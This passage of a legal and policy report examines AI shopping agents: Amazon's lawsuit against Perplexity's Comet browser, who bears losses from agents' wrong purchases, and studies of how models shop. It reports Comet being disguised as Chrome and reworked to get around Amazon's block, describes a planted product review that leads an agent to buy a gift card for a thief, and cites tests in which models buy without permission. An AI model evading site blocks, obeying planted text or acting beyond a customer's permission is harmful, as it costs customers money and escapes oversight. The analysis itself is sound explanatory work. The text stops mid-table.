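American courts haven't yet settled this question, and their only real chance to do so has been Amazon's suit against Perplexity. In March 2026, a district judge found that a customer's permission was probably not enough to let Perplexity's Comet browser into Amazon accounts. An appeals court set her order aside in August. It found that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers, because the customers had, but it didn't find that the customer's permission was enough.

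### From the letter to the amended complaint

Amazon and Perplexity had reached an agreement a year before the lawsuit. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the letter that Amazon's lawyer sent to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms. The agreement had broken down by August 2025, when Amazon restricted Comet. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

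The letter gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday, November 3, to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to identify its agents. Amazon sued the next day. In its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used code instead of a lockpick.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the case. The order barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had collected. Perplexity wanted Amazon to put up a $1 billion bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, but Chesney refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

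Perplexity appealed the next day to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court paused the order before it could take effect on March 17, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On March 30 it extended the pause for the length of the appeal, so the order never kept Comet out.

Three judges heard the appeal on June 11. One worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a law much older than AI agents, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges threw out the order on August 4. Amazon asked on August 18 for a new hearing before 11 judges, and the court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

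Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. No court seems to have ruled on that complaint by early December. The case is back in the district court, and no order against Comet is in force.

### Amazon's claim, premise by premise

Amazon first sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law carries criminal penalties, but a company can also sue under it. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it was allowed, and obtained information from a protected computer that way. The company must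 also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

| Amazon's premise | Perplexity's answer | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The store's servers and its customers' accounts are Amazon's computer system. | The federal law doesn't bar companies from public websites. | Accounts need a password, so this answer covers only Amazon's public pages. |
| Amazon told Perplexity to stay out. | The customer has permission, and the agent follows the customer's directions. | Chesney sided with Amazon. The appeals court didn't decide. |
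| Perplexity entered anyway. | Only customers entered. | The appeals court sided with Perplexity. |
| Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. | The visit is the customer's, so there is nothing to announce. | The appeals court's ruling didn't depend on this. |
| Perplexity therefore broke both laws. | Amazon can't prove any part of its federal claim. | Amazon showed enough loss in the district court, but its claim fails if Perplexity didn't enter. |

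The $5,000 threshold is low for a company like Amazon. In its letter, Amazon counted the cost of tracing Comet, blocking it, and repeating the work when Perplexity got around the block. A few engineers' time on that could easily cost $5,000.

### Who enters the store

The appeals court decided the case on the third premise, and to do so it looked closely at how Comet works. It relied on a description in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others had joined on Perplexity's side. When a customer asks Comet to buy coffee at Amazon, roughly this happens:

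1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it, like any other browser.
2. Comet's agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as to click "Add to Cart".
4. The Assistant clicks, and the customer's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose the clicks but never contact Amazon's servers. Amazon's expert conceded in the district court that Perplexity made no direct requests to them, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

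The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The court held that the Assistant can't be "whoever" because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law could apply to Perplexity because it is a company, but receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as gaining entry, which leaves the customer as the one who accesses the computer.

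Two earlier cases helped Perplexity. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer who was allowed to use a license-plate database took money to look up a plate. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The appeals court relied on this case for the idea that access means entering a system.

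*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) concerned a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to users' computers. A California district court declined to hold the extension's maker liable for that collection, because the extension wasn't communicating with Meta's servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that Comet's agent does more than that extension did, but the two have the same basic design.

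The court also worried that if Perplexity were an intruder, customers who asked Comet to shop for them might be criminally liable for helping it access the site. When a criminal law is unclear, courts prefer the reading that punishes fewer people, and they apply the same reading when a company sues under that law.

#### Amazon's paper towels

Amazon answered that some customers never choose Amazon. In its request for a new hearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it gave the example of a customer who tells Comet only to "order paper towels". In that example, Perplexity's servers pick the store and direct the agent to sign in with the customer's stored password and click through to checkout.

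This argument is stronger than the court's refusal to rehear the case might suggest. The August opinion describes a customer who sends the Assistant to find something on Amazon and plainly means to go there. Someone who asked only for paper towels is much harder to describe as intentionally accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity could reply that a customer who has let Comet use their Amazon login expects it to shop there. That seems right for most people, but less so for someone who signed in months ago to check on a delivery.

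Amazon's other comparison is weaker. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reported Amazon's argument that Perplexity could no more blame its users than an arsonist could blame the postman for delivering a mail bomb. But the postman doesn't know about the bomb, while Comet's customers asked it to shop for them and want the purchases.

The California law gave Amazon a somewhat stronger argument because it also covers a person who causes unauthorized access, as an instruction to click "Add to Cart" seems to do. The court still asked which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and again decided it was the customer. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the two claims "rise and fall together." This is probably the least convincing step in the ruling, since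 a customer and a company can both cause the same access.

### Whose permission counts

The appeals court did not have to decide whether the customer's permission could replace Amazon's. Chesney had ruled for Amazon on that point, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), and an older case supports her ruling.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) involved a company that combined people's social media accounts in one place. The company used its customers' Facebook logins with their consent and caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked it, but the company got around the block. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had broken the federal law by continuing to access Facebook after the letter, even though its customers had given permission.

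The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out because he needs its permission to be in the building as well as his friend's permission to open the box.

This is very close to Amazon's view of Comet, and Amazon's letter relied on it. The August panel distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, observing that the earlier court had concentrated on permission and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. If a court finds that an agent maker accessed a store's computers, the customer's permission probably won't protect the agent maker once the store has told it to leave.

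In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying public data isn't access "without authorization". hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn had told it to stop. The ruling helps an agent that only compares prices on public pages, but not one that signs in to buy.

hiQ's victory also didn't last. A district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its copying and its use of fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray recount. Perplexity has won on much the same law and now faces much the same second round.

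### Three helpers and a bag of coffee

Suppose a customer wants a bag of coffee from Amazon and gets help buying it.

The first helper is a human assistant, who signs in with the customer's password on her own laptop. She is a person and her laptop contacts Amazon's computers, so she clearly accesses them. The customer's permission probably protects her at first. But if Amazon wrote to her and told her to stay out, which is very unlikely, *Power Ventures* suggests that she would break the law by signing in again. So Perplexity can't simply argue that software should have the same rights as a human helper, because those rights are limited too.

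She would be safer if she stayed on the phone, watched the customer's shared screen and told the customer where to click. The appeals court in effect treated Perplexity as if it were doing the same. The comparison is imperfect because a customer using Comet doesn't do the clicking and may not be watching.

The August ruling would also apply to a browser agent that works like Comet but identifies itself, because the customer's browser still makes the requests. But identifying itself may not be enough for the agent to buy the coffee. In its complaint, Amazon asked Perplexity to be transparent and also to respect Amazon's right to limit the agent in private accounts, which is where people check out. Amazon could let the agent look at prices but stop it before it paid. The August ruling wouldn't prevent this, because it only removed Amazon's order against Perplexity and didn't require Amazon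 to serve Comet.

The last helper is a browser agent that doesn't identify itself, as Amazon accused Comet of being. The disguise didn't affect the appeals court's finding on access, because hiding the agent doesn't change whose computer contacts Amazon. It could still hurt Perplexity under contract law, as fake profiles hurt hiQ. It would also look bad in any case where the agent's maker had itself accessed the site, since the court in *Power Ventures* warned that "technological gamesmanship" doesn't excuse a company that has lost its permission.

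Under the August ruling, therefore, the browser's location matters more than whether the agent identifies itself honestly. That is an odd rule for shopping, because a store mostly cares whether it can recognize an agent, and neither that nor the agent's safety depends much on whose computer runs the browser. But the judges were interpreting a 1986 hacking law, and they had good reason not to turn it into a general law on AI agents.

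### Agents that run in the cloud

Comet runs on the customer's own computer, a design that is no longer typical. Muse, OpenAI's dots and Claude Duet each use a browser on a remote computer that the agent maker provides, so their requests to Amazon come from that computer. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites, but these three agents more or less make such connections.

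Amazon might therefore have a better claim under the hacking laws against Meta than it had against Perplexity. If Muse got past Amazon's block from a computer that Meta runs, the facts would be much like those in *Power Ventures*. Amazon doesn't seem to have sued Meta, though.

Meta would still have a decent defense. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the Perplexity case with an older one about Cablevision, a cable company that recorded programs for its customers on its own machines. A court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. Meta could likewise argue that its users press the button and that it only supplies a computer.

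Goldman also cites a case that points the other way, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which made software that brokers used to grab tickets. In Goldman's reading, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG helped them avoid being blocked. The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on AI agents under the federal law, and no appeals court has yet decided which of these comparisons fits them.

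### What Amazon can still do with a contract

The August opinion notes that Amazon may still control access through its terms with users, and it leaves open other kinds of legal claims. Amazon has moved toward relying on its terms, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accepted its conditions of use, but Perplexity may not have. Amazon could argue that Perplexity did accept them when it used its own Amazon accounts in 2024.

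Amazon could also enforce the conditions against customers by closing their accounts or even suing them, but it has little reason to punish people for buying from it. It would be more useful for Amazon to claim tortious interference, meaning that Perplexity wrongly led customers to break their agreements. Wilson Sonsini lists tortious interference among the claims the court didn't address.

The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If this concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it could matter more than the contract claims. The August ruling covers only the facts then before the court, chiefly that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Evidence that they did would reopen the question of access.

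Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. Few people read the terms of every site they visit, so if any website can forbid any tool in its terms, people may break agreements without knowing it. But Amazon made its wishes very clear to Perplexity, and he sees why the law might enforce them. A reasonable compromise would let a store exclude an agent maker it has warned directly, while leaving customers alone. *Power Ventures* already comes close to this for companies that access the site themselves.

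### Why Walmart mostly avoids the question

An agent on the Walmart Agent Gateway, such as Muse, has both permissions in the safe-deposit comparison, the customer's and Walmart's. Its access therefore doesn't depend on whether the customer's permission alone is enough.

Walmart would also be in a stronger position than Amazon if its relationship with Meta broke down. It could stop accepting Muse's tokens, which would leave little doubt that it had withdrawn its permission. Meta's computers presumably contact Walmart's directly when Muse uses the Gateway, so Meta couldn't easily argue that only the customer had accessed Walmart's computers.

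None of this helps with agents that Walmart hasn't approved. If Walmart blocked one of them from its ordinary website and it came back, Walmart would have the same dispute with it that Amazon has with Perplexity. A court might decide that dispute differently, because Walmart is based in Arkansas, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind the courts.

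## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer usually pays first. Walmart charges the card saved in the account, and the customer may not notice the mistake until the box arrives. Whether anyone has to pay the customer back depends on the store's return policy, several companies' terms, and laws written before AI agents existed.

### Walmart's return policy and agent terms

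Walmart offers its ordinary returns process for orders placed by an agent, EconoTimes reported, and that is a good remedy for most wrong orders. The customer doesn't have to show that Muse made a mistake, because Walmart takes back most goods even from people who have changed their minds. It has long allowed 90 days for most products and less for electronics.

The policy helps only if the goods can be returned, though. Walmart has not normally accepted returns of gift cards or prescription medicines, and a customer who has already used a product may also have trouble returning it. Walmart has promised to accept returns, but it hasn't taken responsibility for the agent or offered to pay for other harm, such as a missed birthday or an overdrawn bank account.

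Under Walmart's terms for AI agents, an agent's authorized actions count as the customer's own if they fall within the scope the customer granted, according to Makhana Mornings' *What exactly can your AI shopping assistant buy?* (2026), an article on an Indian business site. The customer must also monitor the agent and promptly report any suspected overreach.

Who pays depends largely on what "scope" means. Suppose a customer lets Muse spend up to $100 without approval and asks it for a phone charger, and Muse buys a $90 speaker. The speaker is out of scope if "scope" means what the customer asked for, but if it means the permissions in the Agent Profile, the speaker is in scope and counts as the customer's own purchase. The second reading is much easier for Walmart to apply, because it can see the profile but not the conversation with Muse. The first fits better with Walmart's rule that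 agents must not go beyond what the shopper intends.

Meta would have broken that rule in the speaker example, and Walmart could block Muse for it. But blocking Muse wouldn't refund the $90, and the coverage of the terms doesn't mention any requirement that agent makers compensate customers.

#### Goods from marketplace sellers

Walmart's general terms are stricter about goods from marketplace sellers. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets customers return such goods only to the seller and only under the seller's own policy. Walmart disclaims responsibility for these sellers and their products as far as the law allows. Its stores have often accepted marketplace returns, but the return clause doesn't require them to.

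The seller's identity matters more when an agent does the shopping. A person on Walmart.com can see the seller's name before buying and avoid an unfamiliar one. An agent might choose the cheapest result without considering who sells it, and the customer could learn only afterward that the return has to go to a company they have never heard of. If the Gateway shows agents who the seller is, customers who want to avoid this could tell their agent to buy only goods that Walmart itself sells.

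The general terms also require individual binding arbitration and bar class actions, according to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the September 9, 2026 version. Few people would go through arbitration alone over one wrong order. According to the same summary, customers must also cover Walmart's costs if they misuse its sites or breach the terms. Walmart could try to recover such costs from a customer whose agent caused them, though it would have little to gain.

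### What other stores and the agent makers accept

Target's rule is blunter than Walmart's. On March 22, 2026, Target changed its terms to prepare for a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini. The new terms, as quoted by TechSpot, treat purchases by an agent the customer has authorized as "transactions authorized by you". Target also doesn't guarantee that an agent will do exactly what the customer intends, and it tells customers to review their orders regularly.

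The news coverage treated this as Target leaving customers with the bill. A Target spokesperson replied that customers could still try to return their purchases as before, according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. So Target and Walmart seem to take much the same position, that the purchase belongs to the customer, who can usually return it.

When SlashGear compared stores' terms in the spring, Wayfair's had a section on AI features but no rule as explicit as Target's, and Etsy's didn't mention shopping agents. ConductAtlas quotes an Instacart clause that covers use of a customer's account by a spouse, dependents and AI agents the customer enables.

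The agent makers' general terms offered customers little help either, at least in their 2025 versions. Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for the actions Claude took for them. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all disclaimed any promise that their AI would be accurate, so a customer would struggle to show that a wrong purchase broke the agreement. Each company also capped what it could owe a user at $100 or the amount the user had recently paid it, whichever was greater. The cap was a smaller obstacle, since many shopping mistakes cost less than $100. Muse, dots and Duet are newer than those terms and may have different rules.

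OpenAI also stayed out of the sale when it introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. The merchant took the payment, shipped the goods and handled returns. This makes returns convenient, since customers can deal with the store as usual, but it also means the company whose software chose the product isn't the one that sold it.

### Why the order usually binds the customer

American law mostly rejects the argument that a customer never agreed to buy the speaker because no human did. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it, which describes both Muse and Walmart's server. New York has its own law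 on electronic records, and a federal law from 2000 also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents.

Section 14 shows only that a contract can exist. Another section connects the contract to the customer by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters explained in their official comments that people act through their electronic agents, and that anyone who uses a tool is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might let these programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adjust the definition of an electronic agent. A court could therefore decide that the old rule doesn't fit an agent that makes its own choices, but a customer who argued this would be asking for a new interpretation.

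#### The rule for mistakes

The same model law lets people cancel an order if they made a mistake, such as typing 100 instead of 10, and the store's automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must tell the store promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them.

This rule seems not to cover the mistakes that agents make. It applies to an error by an individual dealing with another party's program, and when Muse misreads a product name, the individual has made no error. A customer who carelessly approves Muse's wrong order has made an error, but the approval screen gave them a chance to correct it.

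The ordinary law of mistake still sometimes lets a buyer cancel if the seller had reason to know that the order was a mistake. That might help if Muse ordered 80 identical coffee makers for a private house, because Walmart could see that something was wrong. It won't help if Muse ordered one wrong coffee maker, because that order looks like any other.

#### Is Muse the agent, or is Meta?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. The principal has to honor a deal if the agent had *actual authority*, meaning the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted the deal. The principal also has to honor it if the agent had *apparent authority*, meaning the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had permission.

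Suppose a café owner sends an employee to a supplier with an account card and tells her to buy paper cups, but she buys plastic ones. She had no actual authority to buy plastic cups. She did have apparent authority, because the supplier saw an employee with the café's card and had no way of knowing the owner's instructions, so the café must pay. The owner may be able to recover the loss from the employee, because an agent owes the principal reasonable care and obedience.

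A customer who links Muse to a Walmart account has done much the same as the café owner. Walmart knows that the customer authorized Muse but not what the customer asked for. Software, however, can't repay anyone. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

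The customer's best response is that Meta is the agent. Meta is a company, it runs Muse on its own computers, and it offers to carry out errands for people. If a court agreed, Meta might owe its users the care that the café's employee owed the owner. It might also have to tell them about any commission it earned from a store. Meta would presumably answer that it supplies a tool, as a carmaker supplies a car, and that its terms do not make it the customer's agent. No American court seems to have decided this question for a shopping agent.

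Perplexity's success against Amazon could make it harder for customers to avoid paying for an agent's mistake. If Comet's assistant was only a tool and the customer entered Amazon, a store could argue that the customer also bought the wrong item. But other courts don't have to extend a ruling on a hacking law to payments.

### Why the bank may refuse

People who see a charge they didn't want often call their bank. Federal law protects them well if a thief made the charge, but much less if it was made by someone they had allowed to use their card or account. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts.

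| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank account (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unauthorized | Use by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority, and without benefit to the cardholder | A transfer that another person starts without actual authority, and without benefit to the customer |
| A helper who goes beyond the customer's instructions | State law decides whether the helper had authority | Still authorized if the customer gave the helper the card or code, until the customer tells the bank to stop |
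| The customer's maximum loss on unauthorized purchases | $50 | $50 or $500 after a lost or stolen card, depending on how fast the customer reports it, and possibly more after 60 days |
| Wrong or undelivered goods | The customer can dispute the charge | No comparable right |

Under Regulation Z, a customer who disputes the $90 speaker would probably lose however a court describes Muse. If Muse is the customer's tool, no one else used the card, so the purchase can't be unauthorized. If a court instead treats Meta as the person who used the card, Meta probably had apparent authority because the customer linked Muse to the account. The bank could also argue that the customer benefited by receiving a speaker.

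Under Regulation E, apparent authority isn't enough to make a transfer authorized. But the regulation's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave an "access device", such as a card, a code or another means of reaching the account. Under the official commentary, if a family member or coworker with such a device exceeds the authority they were given, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

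It isn't clear how this exclusion applies at Walmart. Muse never receives the card number, so the customer could argue they gave the access device only to Walmart. The bank could answer that Muse's permission at Walmart is also a means of reaching the account. The customer's argument is weaker if they typed their debit card number into a browser agent, since that looks much more like handing the card to a coworker.

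If a customer revokes Muse's access by deleting its profile and Walmart accepts another order from it the next day, Walmart can no longer reasonably believe that Muse has permission. The customer would also have a strong complaint if they set a $50 limit and a fault in Walmart's software let an $80 order through. Someone who pays by debit card should also tell the bank about the revocation, because Regulation E refers to notice to the bank, not the store.

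Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute rules, which can give customers more protection than the law does. Both advertise zero liability for unauthorized purchases, so a cardholder usually doesn't pay even the first $50. But those promises also cover only *unauthorized* purchases, so they don't solve the problem of a wrong purchase by an agent the customer chose to use.

### One $80 order

Suppose a customer with a small printer lets Muse spend up to $100 at Walmart without approval. Muse places an $80 order, Walmart charges the customer's credit card, and the order is wrong. The prices and cartridge numbers in this example are invented. The customer loses $80 at first whatever the mistake was, but their chances of getting it back depend heavily on what went wrong.

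#### A vague instruction

The customer writes, "Get more ink." Muse buys an $80 pack of black and color cartridges that fits the printer, but the customer wanted one black cartridge for $26.

Muse did roughly what it was told, so the customer has little to claim from Meta or the bank. Walmart delivered what its listing described. The customer can return the pack unopened and should get the full $80 back if Walmart sold it. If a marketplace seller sold it and requires the buyer to pay $9 for return shipping, the customer gets $71 back.

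A better instruction would have prevented this. Makhana Mornings contrasts two instructions, one to keep packaging stocked and the other to buy 100 envelopes, once, for no more than 800 rupees including delivery. The second is clearer to the agent and gives the customer better evidence if the agent ignores it.

#### An agent's misreading

If the customer asks for "one black 62 XL cartridge" and Muse orders a 65 XL, the mistake is Muse's, but the customer's first stop is still Walmart's returns desk. The bank will probably treat the order as authorized, and the customer can't easily claim the goods were misdescribed, because the cartridge matches its listing.

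If the customer opens the package before noticing and can't return it, they can seek the money only from Meta. They could use the conversation to show that the request was clear. But Meta could point to its disclaimers, and courts are often reluctant to award money for carelessness that causes only a financial loss. The practical remedy is to ask Meta for a refund. Meta might well pay $80 to keep a customer, though it may have no duty to.

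The customer would be worse off if they had approved the order, because Walmart and Meta could both say that the screen showed "65 XL" and the customer accepted it. The approval step prevents some mistakes but also shifts responsibility for the rest to the customer.

#### A false product listing

This time Muse picks the right cartridge from a marketplace seller. The seller advertises it as a genuine one from the printer's manufacturer but sends a refilled imitation.

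The law helps the customer much more here, and it hardly matters that an agent placed the order. A seller's description is normally part of the bargain, so the customer can reject goods that don't match it. Under Regulation Z, the customer can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

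Regulation Z gives a second option to people who accepted the cartridge and then found that it was fake. They can take their complaint about the seller to the card issuer and withhold any part of the price they haven't paid yet. They must first try in good faith to settle the problem with the seller. The purchase must also exceed $50, which this one does, and normally must have taken place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. It isn't always obvious where an online purchase took place, so the issuer may dispute the location.

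The seller should bear the loss in the end. If it refuses, the customer could turn to Walmart, but Walmart's terms disclaim liability for what other users do. ConductAtlas' *Walmart Not Liable for Third-Party User Conduct* counts similar clauses at 286 of the 352 platforms it tracks. A federal law from 2023 makes online marketplaces verify their larger sellers and disclose contact details for many of them, so the customer may be able to find out who sold the cartridge.

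Using an agent can make it harder to prove what the seller promised, though, because the customer never saw the listing and the seller may have edited it since. The customer may need Muse's record of the listing from the day of the order.

#### Planted text

In the last version, text planted in a product review makes Muse buy an $80 gift card and email the code to a thief, who spends it within minutes. This is more likely with a browser agent than with one that uses the Gateway.

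The customer can't return a gift card that a thief has emptied, so the dispute with the bank matters a great deal. The customer has a better argument here than with the misread cartridge, because a stranger caused the purchase without permission and took the whole benefit. The bank can answer that the stranger never touched the account, and that Muse placed the order with the customer's permission.

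Scams on people raise a similar question. When a thief tricks someone into revealing a bank password and uses it to move money, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation E, has treated the transfer as unauthorized. If the thief persuades the victim to send the money, the victim usually gets no protection because they started the transfer themselves. Muse's purchase seems closer to the second case if Muse counts as the customer's tool. But the customer never saw the thief's story, so a court might reasonably refuse to treat them like someone who fell for a scam.

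The thief owes the money, but the customer will probably never find them. Walmart displayed the review, but a federal law generally protects websites from claims over what their users write. That leaves Meta, which could have built Muse to resist such text. The customer would have to show that Meta's safeguards were unreasonably weak, and no one can fully prevent these attacks yet.

The thief could also be a seller who wants Muse to choose its overpriced ink. The customer would then pay $80 for real ink worth perhaps $30. They would have a weaker case with the bank because they received something of value, but they could probably return the ink.

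### Who should bear the loss

The question of legal responsibility was still "wide open" in June, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Banks have an interest in the question because angry customers call them when an agent goes wrong. Some of the largest banks were warning customers to be careful with AI shopping assistants, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported. Charles Schwab blocks a double-digit number of attempts by unauthorized agents each week, according to Cross.

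Most of the payments industry's proposals would require agents to prove that a customer authorized them. FIS's virtual cards and the card networks' signed requests would both reduce theft. But good proof that a customer authorized Muse also makes it easier for a bank to reject the customer's dispute when Muse buys the wrong cartridge.

Better records could help customers too, if they included the customer's instruction as well as their permission. As Makhana Mornings describes, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a proposed standard for such purchases, keeps one record of the limits the customer set and another of the exact cart and price. Someone could compare the two and see that the customer asked for a 62 XL and paid for a 65 XL. Without these records, the best evidence of Muse's mistake may be a conversation stored by Meta.

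Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab have been working since 2025 on what they call "loyal agents", which would put the user's interests first. If the law required this of agent makers, a customer who got the wrong cartridge would have a clearer claim against Meta.

Stores have a good argument for their position that an agent's purchase is the customer's. The customer chose the agent and set its limits, and Walmart shipped exactly what the agent ordered. If customers could cancel any purchase by blaming their AI, some would do so after changing their minds, and the store couldn't tell who was lying. But this argument supports protecting the store more than it supports protecting the agent maker.

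It would be fairer for the agent maker to pay when the customer gave a clear instruction and the agent still ordered the wrong thing. Meta can improve Muse, while the customer can only watch it. Meta can also spread the cost. If one $80 order in 200 were wrong and impossible to return, a rate invented for illustration, covering those losses would cost 40 cents an order. False claims would add to that. But Congress made a similar choice when it capped cardholders' losses from stolen credit cards at $50, which gave card companies a strong reason to get better at stopping thieves.

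## Do approvals and spending limits keep an agent to what the customer wants?

Customers would need fewer refunds if Walmart's controls stopped wrong orders. A spending limit caps how much an agent can spend without asking, but it doesn't affect which product the agent picks. Requiring approval lets the customer stop any order, but it works only if they read the request and can tell from it that something is wrong.

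Suppose a customer with a $100 limit asks an agent for a coffee machine and a water filter that fits it. If the agent picks a $140 machine, the limit blocks the purchase. If it picks an $18 filter that doesn't fit, the limit won't block the order, but a customer who approves every order could catch the mistake by checking the part number. If it picks an $80 machine when the store sells an equally good one for $70, neither control is likely to help, because the approval request probably shows only the machine the agent chose.

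How much the controls are worth therefore depends on which mistakes agents tend to make and how carefully people read what they approve.

### Agents stay within a budget but buy freely below it

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested 16 AI models, including the recent but no longer newest GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as buyers of clothes and hotel rooms. In each case, the model got a short card with the customer's past reviews, one product, its price, the customer's budget and the return policy. The researchers started with a case in which everything favored buying, then changed one detail at a time, for example by making the sale final or removing the information the customer cared about most, such as whether a shoe runs narrow. They also varied the customer's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only when certain to "just buy the best match".

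The models almost never exceeded the customer's budget. They bought a product priced 20% above the stated maximum in about 0.4% of cases. Below the maximum, price hardly mattered. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought the product in 91–99% of cases, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the budget.

Walmart's limit therefore enforces a rule that models already tend to follow when told the budget. It is still worth having because it works even if something has misled the model. But overspending on a single order doesn't seem to be the typical mistake. A customer who sets a $200 limit because groceries sometimes cost that much also shouldn't expect the agent to hesitate before buying a $180 jacket.

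The models were much worse at deciding whether to buy at all. When told that an item was a poor match for the customer's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time. The models differed more from one another when the card lacked information on the customer's main concern, or when reviews disagreed about it. GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models nearly always held back from buying, even under the most permissive instruction, while GPT-5-mini almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on such weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

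Final sales are a particular worry because Walmart's main remedy for a wrong order is a return. The models declined to buy 92% of final-sale clothes without asking when given the most cautious instruction, but only 17% when given the most permissive one.

Shimizu and colleagues also asked 15 people to imagine themselves as the customer and decide, case by case, whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. When a person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. Giving each model a short list of that person's own rules cut this to 11% to 48%. So written instructions help a good deal, but they are less reliable than a limit that the store enforces.

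These rates probably overstate what would happen at Walmart. The researchers told the models that the customer didn't want interruptions, and gave them a short card instead of a real store. The 15 people were also judging purchases for someone else's profile, and they often disagreed. Even when everything favored buying, they withheld permission to buy without asking in 37 of 63 judgments.

### Position and sales talk

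An agent can be right to buy a coffee machine and still choose the wrong one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a mock online store in which researchers could change the products' order, prices and badges. An agent looked at a screenshot of the product grid and chose one item. Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time, according to a summary in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). The products were placed at random, so a good buyer should have chosen from each half about equally often.

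Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a whole market, in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and paid them. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, even if a better one was on its way. The models in both experiments are now old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about Muse or Duet.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how much money a seller's wording can cost a shopper. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that took a 13% increase, the sentence was worth 13% of the original price to the seller.

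The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models. The results for headphones include these:

| Sentence in the listing | Extra price it offset with GPT-4o | With Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
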